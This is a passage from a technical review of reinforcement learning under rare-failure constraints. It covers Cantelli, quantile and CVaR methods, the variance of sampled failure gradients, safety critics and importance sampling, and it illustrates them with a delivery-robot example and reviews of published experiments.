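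Tangri and Calliess tested the Cantelli method in two simulated environments, with five runs of each algorithm. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid. Each tile of deep snow adds a cost of 2. Each tile of ice adds 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which happens 10 percent of the time, so ice has the lower average cost. The 95th percentile of total cost had to stay below 15. Two standard algorithms, one with no constraint and one with a limit on average cost, learned to cross the ice. A method that limits CVaR met the constraint on average but still had some violations, and only the Cantelli method switched entirely to the snow. This environment suits the Cantelli method unusually well, because the cost of a path through snow doesn't vary, so the method's extra caution has no downside.

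In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs as fast as it can on a limited battery, with random noise added to its movements, and may run out of power in at most 10 percent of episodes. With a battery of 500 units, enough for the untrained policy to be safe, robots trained with the Cantelli method never ran out of power during training, while those trained with the other constrained methods did. CPO learned from a cost that appeared only when the battery died, whereas the Cantelli method used the energy spent at every step, which showed how close the robot was to running out even if no episode had failed. With a battery of 50 units, where agents started out unsafe, the Cantelli method was the only one that kept battery use under control and still performed competitively.

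Never running out is stricter than the target, which allowed it in one episode in ten. The gap would be much wider at the delivery robot's target of δ = 0.001. With δ = 0.1, the cost limit has to be 3 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.3 for a normal distribution. With δ = 0.001, it has to be 31.6 standard deviations above, compared with 3.1.

Cantelli's inequality also holds only for the true mean and variance. It doesn't assume a particular distribution, but estimating those two values still requires samples from the tail. Under the table's third policy, a batch of 400 trips has an 82 percent chance of containing no 60-second trip. The estimated mean and variance would then both be zero, and the policy would pass.

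### Quantiles and certainty equivalents

A learner can also constrain the VaR itself, which avoids conservatism altogether. In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) estimate the (1 − δ) quantile of the cost from each batch of samples and smooth it over time. To lower the quantile, the policy has to make costs above it less likely. The exact gradient also divides by the probability density of the cost at the quantile, which is hard to estimate. Since the density is always positive, leaving it out changes only the size of the step, and adjusting the penalty λ can compensate for that.

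Their published update has the wrong sign on this term, so it penalizes episodes at or below the quantile when it should penalize those above it.

The "tilted" part of the method makes increases in λ smaller and decreases larger when recent cost quantiles have mostly been above the limit. Without this adjustment, λ would rise quickly early in training, when the quantile may be several times the limit. It would come down slowly later, because costs aren't negative and so the quantile can fall below the limit by at most the limit itself. The policy would then stay too cautious for a long time.

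The tests used three navigation tasks in which a robot was allowed at most 15 collision steps in a 1,000-step episode. An algorithm that limited the average number of collision steps to 15 kept fewer than 70 percent of episodes within the limit. The tilted method kept 89 to 90 percent within it when the target was 90 percent, and 93 to 95 percent when the target was 95 percent. It also had a higher return than an earlier quantile method, which approximates the quantile by adding a term to the average cost. In the simplest task with the 95 percent target, the tilted method's return was 14.2 and the earlier method's was 2.1.

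This method aims directly at the limit, so small errors can push the failure probability over it, and some of these results did exceed it. A safe surrogate leaves a margin for such errors. The targets were also 50 to 100 times looser than one failure in 1,000. At that stricter limit, a batch of 1,000 trips would contain only about one trip above the 99.9th percentile, so the estimated quantile would vary widely from batch to batch.

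*Optimized certainty equivalents* are a wider family of risk measures that includes CVaR. They replace the hinge in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with another function g:

min over t of { t + E[g(L − t)] }

With g(x) = x⁺/δ, this is CVaR. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses these measures as constraints, but applies them to the costs of individual steps instead of whole episodes. For a fixed t, each step then has its own modified reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy while an outer loop adjusts t and λ.

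This is convenient, but it doesn't limit the share of failed trips. Like a budget on the average number of unsafe steps, it counts one 50-step stay in the road the same as 50 single-step entries on separate trips, if those steps are weighted equally and there is no discounting.

Lee and colleagues tested a CVaR constraint of this kind on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. An unconstrained agent averaged between 38 and 207 violations per episode, while the constrained agent had none in the last ten evaluation episodes. With the constraint, reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in one task and from 60.2 to 39.2 in another, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in a task that involves pushing an object. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence about rare failures, since a policy that fails in 5 percent of episodes has about a 60 percent chance of completing ten in a row without failing.

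### What sampling does to CVaR

When the distribution of losses is unknown, the learner has to estimate CVaR from sampled trips. The usual policy gradient gives each trip a weight of

(L − q̂)⁺ / (δN)

where q̂ is the estimated VaR and N is the number of trips in the batch. It then makes the actions in heavily weighted trips less likely. Every trip outside the worst fraction δ gets a weight of zero. With δ = 0.001, a batch of 10,000 trips leaves about ten to learn from.

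With a graded loss, the worst ten trips have nonzero weights even if none of them failed, so a policy that is already safer than the target can still learn from its near misses. But the learner has to collect about 1,000 times as many trips as it uses.

It also ignores its best trips, which may be the ones it most needs to learn from. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this *blindness to success* and illustrates it with the Guarded Maze, where an agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a goal. On the short path there is a 20 percent chance of meeting a guard, who takes a random number of points, averaging 32. The short path has the better average return, but the agent is supposed to maximize CVaR at the 5 percent level, which is better on the long path.

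During training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but these were never among the worst 5 percent, so it never learned from them. In most updates, the agent wandered in all of the worst episodes without reaching the guard or the goal, and each episode scored exactly −32. These scores all equaled the estimated quantile, so every weight was zero and the policy stopped changing.

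Greenberg and colleagues call a flat stretch like this a *tail barrier*. It is the same problem that the bare failure indicator has when p is greater than δ. If the worst fraction β of episodes all have the same return, and β is larger than the risk level α, the probability that training escapes within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the probability of escape is less than one in 10 million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because they give a more accurate estimate of the quantile, so the tail is less likely to include a better episode by chance.

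Their remedy starts with α = 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and gradually lowers it to the intended level. On its own, this led the agent to the short path, because early training optimized the average return. The agent found the long path only when the researchers also made guards more common and more expensive in the training episodes. In a driving simulation with α = 0.01, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 percent compared with the baselines. The method requires a simulator or some other control over the training conditions.

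This blindness should affect a constraint less than an objective, because the reward part of the gradient still uses every trip. However, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a CVaR constraint can also get stuck in this maze. In their version, the short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, the long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. When guards appeared in 15 percent of episodes, the agent learned the long path in 60 percent of runs. When guards appeared in 10 percent of episodes, it learned the long path in only 30 percent of runs, and in other runs it took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and so avoided exploring it.

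They therefore gave the agent a separate exploration policy that uses the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost wherever the agent's estimates disagree. This raised the success rates to 100 and 80 percent, with ten runs in each case. The method doesn't make training safe, so it also belongs in a simulator.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) changes the gradient instead. CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, and a quantile, unlike CVaR, can be broken down step by step. A neural network can use every transition to learn the return at each quantile level in each state. At the start of an episode, the algorithm picks a quantile level at random from the tail. After each reward, it calculates the return still needed and the corresponding quantile level in the new state. Actions that tend to do better than that return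 become more likely, including actions in successful episodes. The algorithm adds this quantile gradient to the ordinary CVaR gradient and can phase out the addition during training.

They tested it with 20 episodes per update and risk levels of 0.1 and 0.2, so the ordinary CVaR gradient used only two or four of those episodes. In a maze based on the earlier one, the ordinary method failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new method quickly learned to take the safe path. In a lunar landing task where the right half of the ground gave a very noisy reward, only the new method learned to land on the left nearly every time. In a pendulum-balancing task, the new method achieved high returns while avoiding a region with noisy rewards.

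Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. It's also unclear how well the method would work for a target failure probability of one in 1,000. Their network predicts quantiles at evenly spaced levels, so it would need at least 500 outputs to include a level as extreme as 0.001. The network also can't learn about a gust of wind that never occurred in training, even though it learns from every transition.

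### When the size of a failure matters

CVaR can also be the quantity the designer wants to limit, rather than a substitute for the failure probability. Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful when there is a clear failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. They prefer CVaR for investments, where a rare loss can be so large that its size matters as well as its probability. Luo and Delage also prefer CVaR, because a policy chosen for a single quantile can ignore catastrophes beyond that quantile.

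Suppose two delivery robots each damage something on one trip in 1,000. The first always causes 200 dollars of damage. The second causes 200 dollars of damage in 90% of those cases and 100,000 dollars in the other 10%. A chance constraint treats the robots as equal, but with δ = 0.001 their CVaRs are 200 and 10,180 dollars.

An expected-cost budget would also distinguish the two robots, since the first causes an average of 20 cents of damage per trip and the second about 10 dollars. But if the budget also covers routine costs such as tire wear, the second robot could make up the difference by saving 10 dollars on every ordinary trip. A large company that only cares about its total bill might accept that, but a small operator that one accident could bankrupt probably wouldn't. CVaR is the better limit for the small operator, because savings on ordinary trips don't reduce the average cost of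 the worst ones.

A CVaR limit chosen for severity may do little to limit how often failures happen. If the limit allows the robot's worst trips to go an average of 20 centimeters into the road, a policy that goes 15 centimeters into it on every trip satisfies the limit. A designer who wants failures to be both rare and mild needs a chance constraint on entering the road as well as a CVaR limit on severity.

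## Why sampled gradients say little about rare failures

A learner can keep the chance constraint itself instead of using a surrogate, and use sampled trips to estimate how each change to the policy would affect the failure probability p. These estimates are correct on average, however small p is, but they get noisier as failures get rarer. At one failure in 1,000 trips, the noise is usually larger than the quantity being estimated.

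### The gradient of a failure probability

Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The *gradient* ∇p lists how fast p changes as each parameter increases, so a learner can make the policy safer by moving θ in the opposite direction. If τ is a complete episode and P_θ(τ) is its probability under the policy, then

p = Σ P_θ(τ) · 1_F(τ), summed over all episodes τ

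The indicator 1_F(τ) depends on what happened in the episode, not on θ. The learner therefore only has to differentiate P_θ(τ), and the indicator's jump from 0 to 1 causes no difficulty. Since the derivative of log x is 1/x, ∇P_θ equals P_θ · ∇log P_θ, which gives

∇p = Σ P_θ(τ) · 1_F(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[1_F · S]

where S = ∇log P_θ(τ) is the *score* of the episode. P_θ(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each action and of each transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action probabilities depend on θ:

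S = ∇log π_θ(a_1 | s_1) + … + ∇log π_θ(a_100 | s_100)

The learner can calculate S from its own policy, without a model of the world. This method, called the *score-function gradient*, requires a stochastic policy because a deterministic one has no action probabilities to differentiate.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived this gradient for the probability of staying safe throughout an episode. They knew of no earlier published explicit formula, and previous work had used approximations or replaced the constraint with a bound. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, gives the same formula if the only reward is 1 at the end of a safe episode.

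Unlike in ordinary reward gradients, each action's score is multiplied by the outcome of the whole episode. An ordinary gradient lets the learner ignore rewards received before an action. Here, once the robot has failed, even a safe action can't change the outcome.

### Batches without a failure

In practice, the learner runs N trips and averages 1_F · S over them. Safe trips contribute zero, so all the information comes from the failed ones. If p is 0.001, the probability that a batch of 1,000 trips contains no failures is

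0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The estimated safety gradient is then exactly zero, whatever the policy, so the reward alone determines the update. In the running example, that update usually narrows the margin. Another 37 percent of batches contain a single failure, so the estimate depends entirely on what the robot happened to do on that trip. Only 26 percent of batches contain two or more failures.

To see how noisy the estimate is in general, take a single parameter. The gradient can be written as p · E[S | F], the failure probability times the average score of failed trips. The variance of one trip's contribution is

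p · E[S² | F] − (p · E[S | F])²

Dividing by the squared gradient gives the *relative variance* per trip:

E[S² | F] / (p · E[S | F]²) − 1

An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the relative variance of a one-trip estimate is at least 1/p − 1. Averaging over N independent trips divides this by N, leaving roughly 1/(Np) at best, where Np is the expected number of failures in the batch. A relative standard error of 10 percent therefore requires at least about 100 failures, however many safe trips that takes.

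Lu and Yi give a convergence guarantee for a policy-gradient method that also multiplies failure indicators by scores, and that reuses earlier estimates to reduce noise. The number of simulated steps it needs grows as 1/ε³, where ε measures how far the result may be from satisfying the conditions for a local optimum. Because ε is an absolute error, it has to be below 0.001 for the guarantee to be of much use with a limit of one failure in 1,000, and 1/ε³ is then more than a billion. The bound also includes the noise of the gradient estimates in a constant that depends on the problem, so it doesn't show how the number of steps changes as failures become rarer.

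### One parameter, worked through

Suppose the robot's position sensor is now perfect, but before each trip the robot draws its margin at random from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The trip fails if the margin is below zero. With m = 3.09σ, the failure probability p is 0.001, as in the version solved by hand.

The only parameter is m. If the robot draws the margin m + σz, where z is standard normal, the score is z/σ. Trips with an unusually wide margin have positive scores and trips with an unusually narrow one have negative scores. On failed trips, z is below −3.09. Its average there is −3.367 and its average square is 11.405, so

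∇p = 0.001 × (−3.367/σ) ≈ −0.0034/σ

relative variance per trip = 11.405 / (0.001 × 3.367²) − 1 ≈ 1,005

This is close to the minimum of 999, because failed trips all have similar scores. Even in this favorable case, estimating one gradient with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 100,000 trips, and training may need thousands of gradients.

The learner could use the safe-trip indicator instead, which is 1 for a safe trip and 0 for a failed one. Its average is 1 − p, so its gradient is −∇p, and lowering p is the same as raising the probability of safety. But this estimate is far noisier. The average of z² over all trips is 1, and failed trips account for only 0.0114 of it. The rest now enters the estimate:

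relative variance per trip = 0.9886 / 0.003367² − 1 ≈ 87,000

Every safe trip now makes the margin the robot drew more likely. Trips with wide margins push m up and trips with narrow margins push it down. These pushes almost cancel, leaving only a small imbalance because the failed trips are missing. As failures get rarer, this imbalance shrinks but the noise stays the same.

The learner can fix this by subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from the outcome before multiplying by the score. This doesn't change the average of the estimate, because action probabilities add up to 1 and the average score is therefore zero. With a baseline of 1, a safe trip counts as 0 and a failed one as −1. This is the failure indicator with its sign reversed, so the relative variance falls back to 1,005. Subtracting the average outcome, 0.999, works equally well. But even the best constant only lowers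 the relative variance to about 990, so baselines can't do much about the rarity of failures.

The table repeats the calculation for other failure probabilities:

| Failure probability | Mean margin | Relative variance, failure indicator | Relative variance, safe indicator without a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64σ | 20 | 72 |
| 0.001 | 3.09σ | 1,005 | 87,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.75σ | 1 million | 41 billion |

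Estimating the gradient to 10 percent accuracy requires a number of trips equal to 100 times the relative variance. If one trip in a million fails, that is 100 million trips with the failure indicator and about 4 trillion with the safe indicator. At that failure rate, a batch of 1,000 trips contains no failures 99.9 percent of the time.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, divide training data into critical and normal events and assume that the normal ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average. They prove that leaving out the normal events then doesn't change the average of the estimate and can't increase its variance. If the squared gradient is also unrelated to whether an event is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/p, where p is the frequency of critical events. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity,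 but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so this is the same growth in proportion to 1/p.

Liu and Feng's second assumption doesn't hold in the robot example. With the safe indicator, trips whose margin is within 3.09σ of the mean cancel out on average. Leaving them out reduces the relative variance from 87,000 to 1,005, a factor of 87. Only one trip in 500 falls outside that range, so Liu and Feng's formula would give a factor of 500. The actual reduction is smaller because the trips outside the range have much larger scores than usual. Liu and Feng expect the assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, when the network's weights are random, and say it isn't strictly needed in practice.

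Sampled gradients become less informative about failures as training succeeds, because a safer policy produces fewer failures to learn from.

### Judging each action with a safety critic

Chen and colleagues give two ways to estimate the gradient of the probability of staying safe. The first multiplies the score of every action by an indicator that is 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise, so an episode with even one unsafe step contributes nothing. This is a serious problem early in training, when a poor policy may fail in almost every episode.

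Their second estimator multiplies each action's score by two factors. The first is 1 if the episode has been safe so far and 0 if not. The second is the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode, given the current state and action. A separate learned function, the *safety critic*, estimates this probability. If the robot enters the road at step 60, its earlier actions still contribute to the gradient, each weighted by the critic's estimate for that action.

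Chen and colleagues prove that the critic reduces the variance of the sum of the numbers that multiply the scores. They acknowledge that the theorem leaves out the scores themselves, and they call the claim that the gradient has lower variance an intuition.

The omission matters when failures are rare. Suppose each trip brings the robot to the edge of the road once, where it either brakes or keeps going. Braking leaves a 0.0005 chance of failure and keeping going leaves a 0.01 chance, and nothing else can go wrong. The robot brakes on 18 trips out of 19, so p is exactly 0.001. Its one parameter is the log-odds of braking. Even if the critic knows both probabilities exactly, how much it helps depends on whether the learner subtracts a baseline:

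| What multiplies the score | Relative variance per trip |
|---|---|
| Safe-trip indicator | 220,000 |
| Probability of staying safe, from the critic | 218,000 |
| Failure indicator | 2,110 |
| Probability of failing, from the critic | 20 |

The theorem compares the variance of the multiplier, which falls by a factor of 222 with or without a baseline. But without a baseline, the variance of the gradient estimate falls by only 1 percent, because the critic's values of 0.9995 and 0.99 are both close to 1 and nearly all the noise comes from the score. Subtracting a baseline of 1 turns these values into −0.0005 and −0.01, which differ by a factor of 20. Chen and colleagues' formulas don't include a baseline, so anyone applying them to a target of one failure in 1,000 should add one.

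With the baseline, the critic cuts the number of trips needed by a factor of about 100, because the learner no longer has to wait for a failure. Each time the robot keeps going, the critic assigns that choice a 1 percent risk, including on the 99 out of 100 trips that end safely. But learning that figure from the robot's own trips again requires failures.

Near misses are useful for the same reason. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their paper, that crash data alone may not be enough, because a learner also needs examples of successful escapes from danger. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Liu says that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated tests. His team found that training on both was more effective, and reported a 90 percent improvement in a vehicle's safety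 performance at its test track.

### Experiments with a 5 percent target

Chen and colleagues first tested their estimators on a simulated navigation task, with a target of failure in at most 5 percent of episodes. An agent moved through a square containing five obstacles and earned more reward the closer it stayed to a goal. Its policy sampled a velocity around a mean that depended on 441 weighted functions of the agent's position. The learner updated the policy after each of 250,000 episodes, adjusting the penalty for failure as it went.

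In five runs, both estimators converged to about 95 percent safe episodes and earned similar returns. The version with the critic converged faster and varied less between runs. The critic had only two learned parameters and estimated the probability of staying safe from the distance to the nearest obstacle. That distance has to reflect the action just taken, because a critic that gives every action in a state the same value produces an average gradient of zero.

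For the same task and target, the penalty settled at about 20 with the whole-episode indicator and 10 with the critic. A critic that overestimates the safety gradient by a factor of two would cause this, since half the penalty would then balance the reward. The experiment doesn't establish whether that happened, but the possibility is a reason to judge a policy trained with the critic by its measured failure rate and not by the critic's estimates.

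Chen and colleagues also trained navigation policies with various fixed penalties and measured each over 500 episodes. At the same level of safety, penalizing failed episodes gave a higher return overall than penalizing unsafe steps. The same was true in a second version of the task with one large obstacle, longer episodes and a much simpler policy. This fits the union-bound argument that a limit on unsafe steps rules out some policies that a limit on failed episodes allows.

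The second task was Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land softly on a pad. Chen and colleagues added a speed limit that it had to obey throughout the landing. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 200 landings. They then used two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, in which a simulated robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards, again with ten policies per method:

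| Training method | Lunar Lander, safe | PointGoal1, safe | CarGoal1, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% | 80.6% | 79.9% |
| Limit on unsafe steps | 89.0% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Chance constraint, whole-episode indicator | 93.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Chance constraint, safety critic | 95.3% | 94.3% | 99.1% |

Only the version with the critic reached the 95 percent target in Lunar Lander. It also varied least between runs, and its return was nearly as high as the unconstrained policy's. The whole-episode version got about the same return as the policy trained with a limit on unsafe steps, but was safer.

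In Safety Gym, the critic version earned a return of 6.8 on PointGoal1, compared with 5.6 for the limit on unsafe steps and 14.8 without a constraint. On CarGoal1, the returns were 14.6, 7.9 and 17.7. The safety averages on CarGoal1 may depend on very few runs. Their reported standard deviations are 39.9 points without a constraint and 29.8 with the limit on unsafe steps. We would expect almost exactly these values if two of the ten unconstrained policies, and one of the ten with the limit, were almost never safe and all the others almost always were.

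The results support using a chance constraint when the target failure rate is 5 percent, but they don't test training on rare failures. At 5 percent, the 250,000 navigation episodes would include about 12,500 failures. At one failure in 1,000, they would include 250, enough to estimate about two gradients to 10 percent accuracy in the one-parameter example. In that example, leaving out the baseline multiplies the variance by less than 4 at a 5 percent failure rate and by 87 at one in 1,000.

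### When the failures point in different directions

A batch that does contain failures can still give a poor gradient estimate, because most of what the robot did on a failed trip had nothing to do with the failure. Suppose the robot draws a new margin at each of its 100 steps, with the same mean each time, and fails if any of them is below zero. The mean has to be 4.27σ for p to be 0.001. On a failed trip, usually only one draw caused the failure, but the score sums the terms from all 100. The gradient estimate's relative variance per trip rises from 1,005 to about 5,900.

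If the trip ends as soon as the robot enters the road, the later draws never happen and the figure falls to about 3,500. A perfect critic with a baseline brings the figure back to about 1,000, because it gives almost no weight to the harmless draws. The figure can't go lower in this example, since the only dangerous action is the one that causes the failure, and the learner still has to wait for that action to be drawn.

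The problem grows with the number of parameters. If the robot that draws one margin per trip also has 99 parameters that control the random timing of its lights, which has no effect on safety, each of these contributes a score with mean zero and the same spread as z. The true gradient points entirely toward a wider margin, but an estimate based on one failed trip is typically about 71 degrees away from it (90 degrees would mean no relation), so an update based on that estimate changes the lights much more than the margin. The angle is about 43 degrees with 10 failures and about 16 degrees with 100 failures, which take about 100,000 trips to collect.

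Methods that don't use a score-function gradient avoid some of this noise. *Policy search with rare significant events* compared PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with CMA-ES, which tries random variations of a whole policy and keeps what works. When only one event in ten affected the outcome, PPO scored 24.9 with a small network and 35.7 with a deeper one, while CMA-ES scored 46.2, almost as well as when every event mattered. But those events were still a hundred times more common than the robot's failures. Testing whole policies would still produce too few failures to compare them, because two policies that fail on 5 and 10 trips in 10,000 will usually both complete 100 trips each without failing.

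### Failures that no policy could have avoided

Some failures carry no information about how to improve the policy. If a truck swerves onto the path and knocks the robot into the road, the trip fails whatever margin the robot chose. Such failures count toward p, but their probability doesn't depend on θ, so they contribute nothing to the true gradient. They still add noise to the sampled gradient, because each one leads to an update that makes the robot's actions on that trip less likely.

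In the one-parameter example, suppose p is still 0.001 but half of the failures are unavoidable. The relative variance roughly doubles, from 1,005 to about 2,200, mainly because there are half as many useful failures. If nine out of ten are unavoidable, the relative variance rises to about 16,000, and 10 percent accuracy takes 1.6 million trips. Unavoidable failures are likely to make up most of the total late in training, when the policy has already learned to avoid the others.

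*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same issue in terms of starting scenarios. A scenario can contribute to the gradient only if a small change to the policy would change its failure probability, so one where failure is certain contributes nothing. The paper notes that a scenario's risk is therefore an imperfect guide to how much a learner can gain from it.

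In one experiment, progress stalled at a low failure rate. A simulated four-legged robot, already trained to walk over varied terrain, failed at a rate of 3.58 in 10,000. Over three more rounds of training on randomly chosen terrain, the rate never fell below 3.57, and it was 3.89 after the third. The training method was not the score-function gradient, but it too depended on the few failures that random terrain produced. Deliberately choosing riskier terrain lowered the rate to 2.48 in the same number of rounds, although the two versions also differed in their training settings. At least some of the remaining failures were therefore avoidable.

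When a failure rate stops falling, the designer can't tell from the rate alone whether the gradient is too noisy or the remaining failures are unavoidable. The designer can check by replaying the failed trips in a simulator from a few seconds before each failure, with the same disturbances, and trying other actions. If some action would have kept the robot out of the road, more or better data may help. If the rate of unavoidable failures alone exceeds δ, training can't meet the limit, and the designer has to change the robot, the route or the limit.

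## Getting a usable gradient from rare failures

If one trip in 1,000 fails, estimating a single gradient to 10 percent accuracy takes about 100,000 ordinary trips. The designer can reduce that number by making failures more common in training or by learning from trips that didn't fail. Both methods depend on assumptions that may be wrong, such as a model of the wind or a judgment about which near misses matter.

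### Sampling dangerous trips on purpose

*Importance sampling* draws episodes from a distribution Q, the *proposal*, under which failures are common, and then weights each episode to correct for this. If P(τ) is the ordinary probability of episode τ, its weight is W = P(τ)/Q(τ). Multiplying and dividing by Q gives

p = Σ P(τ) · 1_F(τ) = Σ Q(τ) · W(τ) · 1_F(τ) = E_Q[W · 1_F]

In the same way, the gradient becomes E_Q[W · 1_F · S], where S is the episode's score. A failure that Q makes 100 times as common is weighted by 1/100. Both estimates are correct on average as long as Q can produce every episode that could fail.

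In the base version of the running example, one sideways error lasts the whole trip and the margin m is 3.09σ. A simulator can draw that error from a normal distribution centered on the road's edge instead of on zero. Half the trips then fail. A trip that just reaches the road has a weight of 0.0084, and larger errors have smaller weights. With σ = 1, the average squared contribution is

E_Q[(W · 1_F)²] = exp(m²) · (1 − Φ(2m)) ≈ 0.0000045

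Dividing by p² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of about 3.5 per trip, compared with 999 for ordinary trips. Estimating p to 10 percent accuracy now takes about 350 trips instead of 100,000. In the version where the robot draws its margin at random, centering the draw on the road's edge cuts the gradient's relative variance by a similar factor, from 1,005 to about 3.2.

To find the best proposal, let g = 1_F · S be an episode's contribution to the gradient, and ‖g‖ its length. The variance of the weighted contribution is

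Σ P(τ)² · ‖g(τ)‖² / Q(τ) − ‖∇p‖²

Only the first term depends on Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at least (Σ P · ‖g‖)² and reaches that minimum when Q is proportional to P · ‖g‖. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (Papini, Manganini and colleagues, 2024) proves this for policy gradients, and He and colleagues prove it for the choice of starting scenarios. The ideal proposal samples no safe trips, and it most often samples failures that are likely in ordinary operation and have a large effect on the gradient.

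Even with this proposal, we can't tell which action caused a failure. When the robot also had 99 parameters for the timing of its lights, the relative variance over all parameters together was about 9,700. The ideal proposal lowered it to about 9, and the remaining variance is noise from the lights.

### How a proposal goes wrong

A proposal can produce many failures and still give a bad estimate. Suppose the simulator centers the error at 6.18σ, twice the margin. Nearly every trip fails, but 77 percent of real failures have errors between 3.09σ and 3.5σ. A batch of 100 trips has a 76 percent chance of containing no errors in that range. When that happens, the estimate of p is far too low. A proposal centered on the road's edge with half the usual spread is even worse. It draws very large errors so rarely that their weights grow without limit, and the estimate has infinite variance.

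The proposal can also miss a type of failure entirely. Suppose the robot has a road on one side and a canal on the other, and each causes half the failures. If the proposal pushes the robot only toward the road, it will almost never produce a fall into the canal. The estimate will be about half the true p, with a misleadingly small standard error. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, address this by learning several proposals and mixing them.

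The weights also depend on P. If real position errors have heavier tails than the simulator's, importance sampling will give a precise but wrong estimate of the real failure probability. On a real street, a designer usually can't change the wind. The designer could shift the robot's own actions toward danger instead, but that would cause more real failures.

### Long episodes and effective sample size

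If the proposal changes the robot's action probabilities from π to b, the world's transition probabilities cancel and the weight is a product over steps:

W = [π(a_1 | s_1) / b(a_1 | s_1)] × … × [π(a_100 | s_100) / b(a_100 | s_100)]

Suppose each factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which gives the required average of 1. After 100 steps, a typical weight, the product of these factors, is about 0.0000006, and a few enormous weights make up the average. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) warn in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that such weights can collapse to zero or explode, which makes training unstable.

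The *effective sample size* summarizes how uneven the weights are:

N_eff = (ΣW)² / ΣW²

Ten equal weights give an effective sample size of 10, while weights of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. In the example with factors of 0.5 and 1.5, adding one to the effective sample size would take nearly 5 billion trips.

But the effective sample size measures how well the batch represents ordinary trips, not how much we can learn from it about failures. With the error centered on the road's edge, 14,000 trips have an effective sample size of one, yet they estimate p as accurately as 4 million ordinary trips. They are nearly useless for estimating the average return, which depends on ordinary trips.

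One remedy is *defensive* sampling, which draws a fraction β of the trips from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/β. The table shows the effect with β = 0.1, for large batches:

| Where the simulator centers the error | Relative variance of p | With normalized weights | Effective sample size per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 999 | 999 | 100 |
| Road's edge | 3.5 | 14,000 | 0.007 |
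| Edge on 90% of trips, zero on 10% | 4.0 | 13 | 13 |

The estimator in the third column divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips, as is common in reinforcement learning. This introduces a small bias but often reduces the variance. Here it makes the edge-centered proposal worse than ordinary sampling, because the sum of the weights depends on ordinary trips, which the proposal almost never draws. Defensive sampling avoids most of this problem.

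Andam and colleagues also cap large weights and apply the weights over short windows instead of whole trips. Every contribution to the estimate of p is zero or positive, so capping can only lower the estimate, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

Disturbing fewer steps often helps. Suppose the robot gets a fresh error at each of its 100 steps and has a margin of 4.27σ. Centering every error on the road's edge gives an average squared weight with about 790 digits. A real failure almost always comes from one large error, so the simulator can instead pick one step at random and shift only that step's error. If the weight accounts for all 100 steps the simulator could have picked, the relative variance is about 4.8.

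### Learning where to sample

For most robots, nobody knows in advance which disturbances cause failures. The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal in rounds. In each round, it samples trips from the current proposal, selects those that failed, and adjusts the proposal to make them more likely, using the weights to correct for having sampled from the proposal. If too few trips fail, Corso and colleagues temporarily relax the definition of failure so that a fixed fraction of trips always counts as failures.

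Suppose that fraction is a tenth and the robot's error starts centered on zero. The worst tenth of trips have errors above 1.28σ, with an average of 1.76σ, so the next proposal is centered there. A second round moves the center to about 3.32σ, and a third moves it to 3.37σ, the average error of real failures. The relative variance is then 3.5 again, even though the first batch may have contained no failures. This method needs a graded measure of how close each trip came to failing, and it can center the proposal in the wrong place if the trips that come closest aren't like the ones that fail.

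*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines the cross-entropy method with defensive sampling to estimate how often language models make very rare errors. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also uses a defensive mixture, to certify a small failure probability for a control system.

For tasks with many steps, Corso and colleagues train a proposal that chooses its action from the current state. One version resembles a policy gradient in which the reward is the weighted failure indicator. The other uses a learned value function and picks each action with probability

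(usual probability × risk after the action) / present risk

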